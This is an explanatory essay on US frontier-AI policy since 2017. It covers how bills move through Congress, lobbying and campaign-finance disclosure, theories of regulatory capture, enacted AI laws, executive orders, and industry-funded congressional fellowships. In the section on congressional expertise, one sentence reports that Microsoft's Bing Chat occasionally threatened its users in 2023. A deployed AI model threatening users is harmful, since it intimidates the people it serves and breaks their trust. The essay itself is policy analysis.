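# Lobbying, political influence and regulatory inaction on frontier AI in the United States since 2017

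## What counts as regulating frontier AI, and how can companies influence Congress?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Members of the United States Congress have introduced hundreds of AI bills since 2017, but none that became law gives frontier developers a binding safety duty. Over the same years, the developers have briefed lawmakers, employed lobbyists and, along with their executives and investors, put money into elections. Critics see a connection between this activity and the lack of binding rules, while others answer that Congress fails to legislate on most things, with or without lobbyists. Judging between these views requires knowing how a bill gets through Congress and how a company can influence it along the way.

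### Frontier models and binding rules

Lawmakers have mostly defined frontier AI by the computing power used to train it. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, uses the same computing threshold and would add two tiers for bigger firms, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending, measured over 36 months. Computing power is only a proxy for capability, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of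 the same computation. California has told a state department to review its definitions every year from 2027.

Binding regulation is a legal duty backed by a penalty. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and violations carry civil penalties. The FRONTIER Act would set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaching similar duties. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

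Most federal AI policy takes other forms. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no federal law that established broad powers to regulate AI. It found voluntary commitments, which companies can later drop; guidelines, such as the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology; research funding; and rules for the government's own use of AI, such as a requirement that agencies keep an inventory of the systems they run. Purchasing rules can reach a developer through the terms of a government contract, but only if the developer wants the contract. Export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and related technology abroad, do bind companies, but they don't cover the testing of models in the United States.

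Voluntary commitments can become legal duties. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was too uneven, and made it compulsory. Even without a statute on frontier AI, developers are still liable for fraud, negligence and breach of contract. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that these old general rules are enough, and that statutes written for one technology tend to entrench the largest companies. On this view, Congress's inaction is not a failure.

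### The path of a bill

A federal bill must pass the House and the Senate in identical form and then go to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the stages, at most of which a bill can fail without anyone voting against it.

| Where the bill is | Who decides | How it can end there without a vote |
|---|---|---|
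| Committee | The chair | The chair never takes it up |
| House calendar | Leaders of the majority party | They never schedule it |
| Senate calendar | The majority leader, and any senator who objects | A senator signals an objection (a "hold") and the leader moves on to other business |
| Between the chambers | Leaders and negotiators in both | The other chamber ignores the bill, or the two never settle on one text |
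| The president's desk | The president | The president leaves it unsigned after Congress has adjourned |
| End of the two-year Congress | Nobody | Every unfinished bill lapses |

Committees receive far more bills than they can study, and most go no further because the chair doesn't take them up. A bill the chair does take up goes to a markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Chairs rarely schedule a markup unless they expect to win the vote. In the House, most bills that reach the floor go through a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. For a contested bill, leaders instead use a special rule, which sets the terms of debate and lets a simple majority pass the bill.

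Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where no rule lets a simple majority end debate on it. Opponents can therefore filibuster, which means prolonging debate or threatening to. To stop them, 16 senators sign a motion for "cloture", the Senate waits two days of session, and then 60 of the 100 senators must agree. Up to 30 more hours of consideration follow before the final vote, which takes only a simple majority. Supporters may need cloture twice, first to bring the bill up and then to reach a final vote. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which it seldom does.

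On 23 July 2026, for example, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act and the House sent it to two committees, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's page *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

This process favours a bill's opponents, who can stop it at any one stage, perhaps by persuading a single chair, while its supporters have to win at every stage. It also makes influence hard to study, because a bill that never gets a floor vote leaves no list of who was for and against it. The same obstacles also stop bills that no company has lobbied on, so a bill's failure is weak evidence that someone deliberately blocked it.

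One way around the obstacles is to attach a measure to a must-pass bill, which Congress has to enact. Examples are appropriations bills, without which government agencies lose funding, and the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A small AI measure attached to one of these needs the consent of the people negotiating the larger bill, but it doesn't need its own floor time. According to the Congressional Research Service, nearly half of the AI bills that had become law by May 2025 were provisions in such legislation. However, the measure then depends on a negotiation about something else, and a negotiator can drop it late and in private.

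Much of the fighting over AI bills concerns preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors name SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the targets. It would leave states free to protect minors and to regulate how people and businesses use AI. A moratorium, by contrast, bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, and can do so without creating any federal duties to replace them. The effect of preemption on safety thus depends on what federal rules accompany it. A company that asks for preemption may sincerely want one national standard, or it may want the state rules gone.

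### What a lobbying disclosure contains

The main public record of corporate lobbying comes from the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Lobbying firms and organisations with in-house lobbyists must register with and report to both chambers of Congress, as the U.S. Congress' *LD User Manual* (2019) explains. Small operations are exempt. Since January 2025, guidance from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House has set the threshold at $16,000 of expenses a quarter for an organisation with in-house lobbyists and $3,500 of income for a lobbying firm.

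Each quarterly report gives a total, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and names the lobbyists, the issues and often the bill numbers they worked on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. A company's total covers staff pay, office overhead and payments to outside firms, according to *New Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2009), a note to clients from the law firm Akin Gump. The outside firms report those payments as income in their own filings, so adding their income to the company's total counts the money twice.

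The omissions in these reports matter more than the rounding. A company does not have to divide its total among bills, so a report that lists the FRONTIER Act beside a tax bill and a chip subsidy does not show how much the company spent on each. It also does not have to say whether it supported a bill, opposed it or helped to write it, which members its lobbyists met, or what they asked for. The law does not count public advertising or grants to think tanks as lobbying. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist, so an engineer who occasionally briefs a senator may never appear in a report. Finding out what a company wanted requires its letters, its testimony or a leaked draft.

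### Campaign money

Federal law bars a corporation from giving its own money to a candidate for Congress. Its executives and employees may each give up to $3,500 of their own money per candidate per election in the 2025–26 cycle. The company may also sponsor a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary donations from staff and can give up to $5,000 per candidate per election. Registered lobbyists and the organisations that employ them must report their campaign contributions twice a year, a requirement that the Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure* traces to the reforms of 2007.

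The large sums go to super PACs and social-welfare nonprofits. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts, including corporate money, so long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. It must name its donors. A social-welfare nonprofit may also pay for political advertising if politics is not its main purpose, and it generally need not tell the public who funds it. When such a group gives to a super PAC, the filing names the group but not the group's donors. Filings also don't show whether a founder's personal donation follows the company's wishes or the founder's own views on issues such as taxes and abortion.

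### How influence might work

The most familiar account of corporate influence is exchange, in which a company gives money or hints at a future job and a lawmaker gives a vote or a favour in return. Economists have modelled this as an implicit bribe, which needs no explicit deal. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) also describes a version in which officials who would like to serve the public hold back for fear of retaliation. After a super PAC has spent heavily against one member of Congress, the threat of similar spending may be enough to deter others. If influence works through exchange, money or the threat of it should change what lawmakers do.

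Another account is that companies influence lawmakers through information. Lobbyists know things lawmakers do not, such as what a test can detect or what a rule would cost, and lawmakers change their minds because of what they hear. Some of that is ordinary good government. But a company can also choose which facts to pass on, or supply so much technical material that nobody else can keep up, which legal scholars call information capture. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 2,664 public comments that people and organisations had sent to federal agencies about AI, and found little sign of it. At equal length, comments from businesses cited less evidence than the others did. That result covers only open written comments to agencies, and private briefings in Senate offices are probably more important.

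In 2006 Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff proposed a third account, in which lobbying is a subsidy. Lawmakers don't have enough staff to pursue all their goals, so lobbyists help those who already agree with them by drafting text, counting votes and preparing questions for hearings. These allies get more done without changing their minds or selling their votes. This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with friends, which makes little sense if their job is to change minds. The account fits promoting a bill better than blocking one, since a chair who wants to ignore a bill needs hardly any help.

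Companies can also influence Congress before there is a bill. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, and 15 of them named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and remedies lawmakers discuss. The interviews record what well-placed people believe, but they cannot establish what Congress would have discussed without the companies' influence.

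### When influence becomes capture

Regulatory capture is a stronger charge than influence. Carpenter and Moss define it as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. They added the intent requirement because earlier scholars had been too quick to infer capture from results. The economist George Stigler had taught that one should deduce a rule's purpose from who gains by it. But almost every rule benefits somebody, and an industry can benefit by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a policy that serves the public well.

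One of Carpenter and Moss's examples concerns limits on cotton dust in factories. Large firms that had paid to comply stopped asking for changes, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law would also have kept the rule in place. Similarly, an AI developer's support for safety rules that its smaller rivals can hardly afford does not by itself amount to regulatory capture, nor does being content to see Congress do nothing.

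According to Carpenter and Moss, proving capture requires an account of the public interest that is open to challenge, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and evidence that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Capture can weaken regulation as well as create it, and they call the weakening kind "corrosive". They count federal preemption among the possible tools of corrosive capture. In the 1990s and early 2000s, federal banking regulators used preemption to shield national banks from state mortgage laws.

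This test is hard to apply to a law that never passed, because there is no earlier rule to compare it with. The comparison must instead be with what Congress would have done had the companies acted differently. Good evidence would include a documented act, such as a company's request that a chair drop a provision, and signs that the provision would otherwise have survived, such as a count of committed votes or the progress of a similar measure that no company opposed. That would establish influence. To establish capture, one would also have to argue that the provision served the public, and people who agree on every fact may still disagree about that, as Dickinson's case against new statutes shows. Carpenter and Moss concede that such a high standard will miss some real cases. If the decisive conversation took place in private, companies may have influenced Congress even though no one can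 prove it.

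## What has Congress enacted on AI since 2017?

Congress has enacted legislation on AI in every two-year session since 2017. Almost all of it concerns the government's own work: funding research, ordering studies, and directing how federal agencies buy and use the technology. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 puts binding duties on private companies, but only on online platforms. By early December 2026, Congress had imposed no safety duties on developers of frontier models.

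The figures for introduced bills in the table below come from two editions of a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), the *2021 AI Index Report* (2021) and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and from the *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. These sources define an AI bill differently, so the rows are not directly comparable.

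| Congress | AI bills introduced | Main AI measures enacted | What the enacted measures do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–18) | Fewer than 162 bills, laws and reports together (Stanford HAI) | AI sections of the 2019 defence act | Organise the Pentagon's AI work; create an advisory commission |
| 116th (2019–20) | 173, including laws (Stanford HAI) | National AI Initiative Act; AI in Government Act; IOGAN Act | Coordinate and fund research; guide agencies' use of AI |
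| 117th (2021–22) | Roughly 80 in 2022 alone (inferred from Stanford HAI) | AI Training Act; Advancing American AI Act; parts of the CHIPS and Science Act | Train federal buyers; make agencies list their AI systems; support research |
| 118th (2023–24) | 392 (Stanford HAI); over 150 (Brennan Center) | AI sections of the 2024 and 2025 defence acts. Count: 4 in 2024 (Stanford HAI); none (Brennan Center) | Mostly govern military use and research |
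| 119th (2025–26) | Session unfinished, no final count | TAKE IT DOWN Act; AI sections of the 2026 defence act | Make platforms remove intimate images; govern military and intelligence use |

### Research and advice, 2017 to 2020

In December 2017 members of both parties introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, one of the first bills in Congress about AI as a whole. It would have done little more than require the Commerce Department to set up a committee to advise on questions such as jobs, bias and American competitiveness. The bill lapsed with the 115th Congress, but the defence authorisation act of August 2018 included most of its definition of AI. That act required the Pentagon to put a senior official in charge of coordinating its AI work, and it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise Congress and the president.

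Stanford HAI counted 486 documents from the 116th Congress that mentioned AI, more than triple the number from the previous Congress. They were 173 pieces of legislation, 70 committee reports and 243 Congressional Research Service reports.

The most important law of the period, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed as part of the defence act for 2021. President Trump vetoed the defence act for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. The AI provisions set up a White House office to coordinate federal research, a committee of outside advisers, and a programme of research institutes under the National Science Foundation. They also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop a voluntary risk management framework for AI. Congress, rather than the agency, therefore decided that federal guidance on AI risk would carry no penalties.

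The AI in Government Act became law a few days earlier, as part of the December 2020 spending act. It created a centre at the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to help other agencies adopt AI. It also required the White House budget office to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. The IOGAN Act, a rare AI measure that passed on its own, directed two science agencies to support research on detecting synthetic images and video.

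None of these laws drew a line that an AI developer could break.

### More bills after ChatGPT

The 117th Congress passed similar laws. The AI Training Act of October 2022 required training for federal staff who buy AI systems. The Advancing American AI Act, part of that December's defence act, required agencies to keep inventories of the AI they use. The CHIPS and Science Act paid companies to build semiconductor factories in the United States and authorised research in several fields, including AI.

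Some members did propose duties for private companies. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, first introduced in 2019 and again in 2022, would have required large firms to assess the effects of automated systems that make decisions about people, for instance in hiring or lending. No version has become law. The bill addressed the use of algorithms on consumers, and Congress was hardly discussing a duty for developers to prevent a catastrophe yet. In the summer of 2023, George Washington University's *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI* (2023) found that bills of the 117th Congress had mostly dealt with what were by then called near-term risks, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, manipulation and market power. "Existential" risk from systems that escape human control had entered the debate only in the preceding months.

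For roughly the first five years after 2017, there was little frontier regulation for companies to hold off. If lobbying did stop a binding law, it did so mainly in the 118th and 119th Congresses, or earlier through agenda-setting.

Members of Congress proposed many more AI bills after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Stanford HAI counted 171 proposed bills in 2023 and 221 in 2024, almost three times as many as in 2022. Four passed in 2024. State legislatures passed 131 AI laws that year, up from 49 in 2023.

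Congress again legislated on AI mostly through the defence acts. The act for 2024 required the Pentagon to pay outsiders for finding flaws in the AI models it was adopting, and to run a prize competition for tools that detect or mark generated media. Senate leaders meanwhile held private forums and produced a policy roadmap instead of a bill. In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved one bill that would have imposed duties on companies, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, but the full Senate never voted on it.

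### Binding duties for platforms in 2025

President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, after a version had lapsed in the previous Congress. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including realistic fakes made with AI. Platforms that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They had a year to set up a removal process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

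These duties are binding, and they cover one of the most common harms from image generators. They fall on whoever publishes the image and on the site that hosts it. The act does not require the company that trained the generator to test it or to stop it from producing such images.

Whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act counts as AI regulation depends on the definition. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026), a study of the risks of synthetic voices published almost a year after the act was signed, states that no AI regulatory bill has passed Congress. That is true of laws aimed at AI developers but not of all federal law on AI, because the act expressly covers AI-generated images.

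In December 2025 Congress passed the defence act for 2026, whose AI provisions concern how military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The act also requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for contractors that supply it with AI. Several frontier developers sell to the Pentagon, so this provision comes closer to regulating them than most of what Congress has enacted. But the requirements protect the military's systems and, like any purchasing rules, apply only to companies that choose to sell to it.

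Members of Congress also introduced bills with wider duties. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a federal testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model in violation. The FRONTIER Act followed in July 2026. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a September markup a month later.

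Narrower bills also stalled. The Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act of 2025 would prohibit child pornography made with AI, an aim that few members would want to oppose in public, and it doesn't threaten any large developer's business. In June 2026, more than a year after the bill's introduction, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as introduced.

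### The defence bill of December 2026

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) had not changed this record by 8 December 2026. The text did not yet have a number, and neither chamber had voted on it.

The bill is a good example of must-pass legislation that carries measures on other subjects. Its nine divisions include one on water projects, one on forests and one that authorises the State Department. Only one of the 32 sections in the title on research and testing names artificial intelligence in its heading. That section would set up a pilot programme in which the Pentagon tries out automated tools for managing the security of data in AI systems. This fits the pattern of earlier defence acts. The research title alone doesn't show what the whole bill would do, because a general duty on developers would more naturally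 belong in the intelligence division or in the last one, "Other Matters".

Some proposals that autumn would have affected AI companies more directly. In September, Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on an attempt to use the bill to exempt AI companies from parts of competition law. Such an exemption might help the companies cooperate, but it would not impose a safety duty on them. In October, a separate bipartisan Senate bill proposed new reporting requirements for large AI contractors and voluntary guidance for them (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). That same month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to use the defence bill to set safety and ethical limits, though these would apply to the Pentagon's own development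 of military AI.

### Why the counts differ

Even for the 118th Congress alone, published figures differ on how many AI bills were introduced ("dozens," over 150, or nearly 400) and how many became law (none or at least four), though all these figures can be right.

| Source | Which bills it includes | Result | AI sections inside larger laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2021 edition | Any bill or law with an AI keyword | 173 in the 116th Congress; no separate figure for enacted laws | A larger law that mentions AI is one item |
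| Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | Legislation containing the term "artificial intelligence" | 392 proposed in 2023–24; 4 passed in 2024 | A larger law is one item, however many AI bills it absorbed |
| Brennan Center | Bills that would do at least one of seven things, nearly all regulatory | Over 150 in the 118th Congress; none enacted | No stated rule |

Sources disagree first on how much of a bill has to be about AI for it to count. Bloomberg Government, a data service, counted 173 measures in the 116th Congress by searching for AI keywords in legislation, whether passed or only introduced. A long spending bill with one sentence on machine learning would qualify. By contrast, the law firm Mintz (2023) found over 100 bills that mentioned AI by September 2023, but tracked only those that were mainly about regulating AI or would set up significant AI rules or programmes.

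The Brennan Center's tracker includes a bill if it would restrict high-risk AI, require evaluations, transparency or labels, create or name a regulator, impose liability, restrict the data behind AI systems, or order a study to inform regulation. It excludes bills that only train federal buyers or fund a research institute, so a Congress could enact several AI laws and none would appear in the tracker.

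The other big discrepancy arises when Congress enacts an AI bill as part of a larger law, as it did with the National AI Initiative Act. Representative Eddie Bernice Johnson introduced the act in March 2020 as H.R. 6216, which never became law, but negotiators put a version of its text into the defence bill, H.R. 6395, which did. A count by bill number therefore records a failure, a keyword search finds one enacted law, the defence act, and a count of provisions finds a whole division on AI. Stanford HAI says in a footnote that its total of 27 American AI laws from 2016 to 2024 may be too low, because a defence act can include many smaller bills and still count once. The Brennan Center's tracker gives each bill a status such as pending, failed or passed into law, but has no category for a bill whose text was enacted inside another. Its "none enacted" is most safely read as meaning that no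 bill on its list became law under its own number.

The success rate of AI bills also can't be calculated by dividing the 4 laws of 2024 by the 221 bills, which would give 2 per cent. A law passed in one year may have started as a bill in an earlier one. Members often introduce the same text in both the House and the Senate, and at most one of the two bills can become law. A bill that lapses usually comes back in the next Congress, so a single proposal can count as several failures before it passes, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did.

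The common claim that Congress considered hundreds of AI bills and passed none is true only of a list like the Brennan Center's. It is also a poor measure of resistance to frontier rules, because most of those bills were about deepfakes, federal agencies, research or other matters, and none of these counts separates out the bills that would bind frontier developers. There were far fewer of those, and none had become law under any method of counting.

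### What presidents did instead

On 21 July 2023, while Congress debated, President Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their models internally and externally before release, to protect the models' weights (the numerical parameters that make it possible to copy a model) from theft, and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to report publicly on what their systems could and couldn't do, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple in 2024.

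Several of the commitments applied only to future models more powerful than the best then available, and the text named no inspector and set no penalty. According to the text, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. Congress never enacted those regulations, so the commitments became the main federal statement of what developers should do.

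Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, went further. Most of it gave tasks to federal agencies, but one part bound developers. That part relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California later adopted, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model and its weights, and the results of safety tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

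The reporting requirement was binding regulation under the definition used here, since the Defense Production Act makes wilful refusal to provide such information a crime. A company had to disclose bad test results, but the order did not require it to fix the problem or give any official the power to stop a release. Critics objected that Biden was stretching a law about defence production to supervise commercial software. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never issued a final version.

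Agencies were also writing rules under existing laws. Stanford HAI counted 59 AI-related federal regulations from 42 agencies in 2024, up from 25 regulations in 2023. Like the count of bills, this figure covers anything related to AI, so it is a poor measure of rulemaking on frontier models.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered officials to review everything that agencies had done under it and to suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of American leadership in AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes federal policy after that as a shift toward deregulation, while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills. By the end of 2025 Trump was using executive orders against the state laws. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Trump could end it alone because it came from an executive order,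 but he would have needed Congress to repeal a statute.

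## How do AI companies supply the expertise that lawmakers rely on?

Congress employs few people with the technical knowledge needed to write binding rules for frontier models, while AI companies employ many. The companies share this knowledge with federal policymakers through briefings, testimony, staff fellowships, academic research and written comments to agencies.

### Why Congress looks outside

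From 1972 to 1995, Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment. The office produced about 750 reports at the request of committee chairs, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, oversaw it, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Republicans led by Newt Gingrich, the House Speaker, closed it as part of a push for smaller government. At the time it cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, estimates that a modern equivalent would cost closer to $100 million.

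The nearest replacement is a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The team started in 2019 and has grown from 49 people to more than 100, but AI is only one of its subjects. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, calls it "better than nothing". Individual offices struggle to hire specialists because AI companies can offer salaries and shares that Congress can't match. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in congressional offices, said two-thirds of its fellows wanted to stay on but just under a third could (Bordelon, 2023, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*).

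AI companies did not create this shortage, since Congress closed the office long before frontier models existed. Congress could rebuild the office at any time, and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) urged it to do so. Kosar's explanation for why it hasn't is that voters assume Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to argue for more.

More staff would solve only part of the problem, because some of the facts exist only inside the companies. Bing Chat, a search assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023, occasionally threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on the decisions that led to them. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues similarly complained that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about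 its earlier models. An adviser employed by Congress would know what to ask but could not make a developer answer. President Biden's short-lived reporting order could compel answers, but they went to the Commerce Department.

### Briefings, trips and hearings

Moore founded TechCongress because of his experience as an aide to Representative Henry Waxman. He had to work out Waxman's position on a cybersecurity bill, but nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he took them to a big technology company. Doing so made him "deeply uncomfortable".

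Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, says aides who work on AI come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something about it. Transformer reported that company-sponsored briefings provide much of the knowledge they lack. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues also described private meetings, panels and dinners, and one said that an elected official who refuses to meet a lobbyist appears to be snubbing them.

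AI companies supply some of this expertise on trips for congressional aides. *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break* (Moore, 2025) reported that aides attended sponsored conferences and company tours with Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX during the August 2025 recess. In June 2026, *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and others. The group included staff of the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. The companies they met were lobbying Congress to override state AI rules.

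A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies gain from being the best informed. They prefer to argue over technical details, where they have data that lawmakers lack, much as the military does in debates about strategy. The staffer recalled a hearing where former senior officials who had worked on cybercrime represented a cryptocurrency exchange. They mixed helpful information with points that suited the company. A lawmaker without an independent adviser has trouble telling the two apart.

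Hearings put the companies' statements on the record, where other witnesses can contradict them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzes the themes of the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings, where OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified in 2023. Citing that work, Tran and colleagues say that industry has an enormous advantage over other groups in congressional testimony. But the series also included a session on "insiders' perspectives", with witnesses who had left AI companies. Such witnesses know some of what the companies keep private and have no duty to present the companies' case.

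Congress has also brought in company leaders more directly. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and the Senate invited executives to its private forums in 2023.

### Fellows on other people's payrolls

In a fellowship, an outside organisation pays a specialist to work as an aide to a member of Congress or a committee for a year or two. TechCongress trains its fellows in memos, letters and hearings, which it calls the machinery of Congress.

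In 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has funded science fellows in government for 50 years, placed six AI specialists in the Senate. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 per cent of the money, and foundations, nonprofits and individuals gave the rest. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, proposed the idea to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July. He then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies.

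The programme moved quickly. Wagstaff (2026), who became Senator Mark Kelly's AI adviser, was interviewed on 15 August, received an offer on 18 August and flew to Washington on 30 August. Other fellows joined the Senate Banking Committee and the offices of Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds, two of the three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Two of the six fellows had previously worked for large technology companies.

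Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and compared it to banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. AAAS replied that no company could influence who became a fellow or where they went. Mundie argued that anyone who wants to make good policy should talk to the people building the technology. Senator Ron Wyden also hosted a fellow. An aide said Wyden set the direction of the office's technology work and would like Congress to pay for permanent experts instead.

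The AAAS rule stops a company from placing a chosen person in an office, but fellows still have an interest in a later job at one of the companies, and donors still have an interest in senators hearing from people who share the industry's outlook. Opinions differ on how fellows affect an office's views. The former staffer in Wei and colleagues thought that technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to attempt the most extreme regulation, while Moore thought it makes the office better at resisting special interests. Both could be true, since the same expertise can help someone recognize an unworkable rule or a false claim about what a rule would cost.

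TechCongress began with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but by 2023 it no longer took corporate donations. Its fellows can also help write rules for the industry. B Cavello, a 2021 fellow, supported Wyden's work on algorithmic accountability, the subject of one of the few bills of that period that would have bound private companies.

Kosar worries most about turnover. Fellows usually leave Congress within a year or two, and the next office to face the same question has to start again.

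### The dispute over Horizon

Another group of fellows has drawn criticism because their funders fear AI. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays specialists $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Its first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker run by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. Moskovitz has identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members believe AI could cause a catastrophe. The couple's other foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

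Stretton made the same objection to Horizon as to AAAS, that a funder should not pay for staff who work on policies in which it has an interest. The newspaper's examples concern export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Horizon's own profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee credited her with "supporting export controls". Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted another fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking the whole effective altruism movement for promoting AI "doom", which critics called a distraction from growing public concern.

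Horizon responds that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets host offices decide what the fellows work on. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that the fellows hold a wide range of views. Some fellows have published essays against the movement's apocalyptic arguments and against burdensome AI regulation.

The newspaper's examples show that funders and offices wanted similar policies, but they don't show that a fellow changed a bill. National-security hawks favour export controls for their own reasons, and Banks might have introduced the same bill without a fellow. The complaint also does little to explain why Congress has not regulated frontier AI. People who fear a catastrophe generally want more duties for developers, so if Horizon's fellows had strongly influenced Congress, it should have moved toward imposing them.

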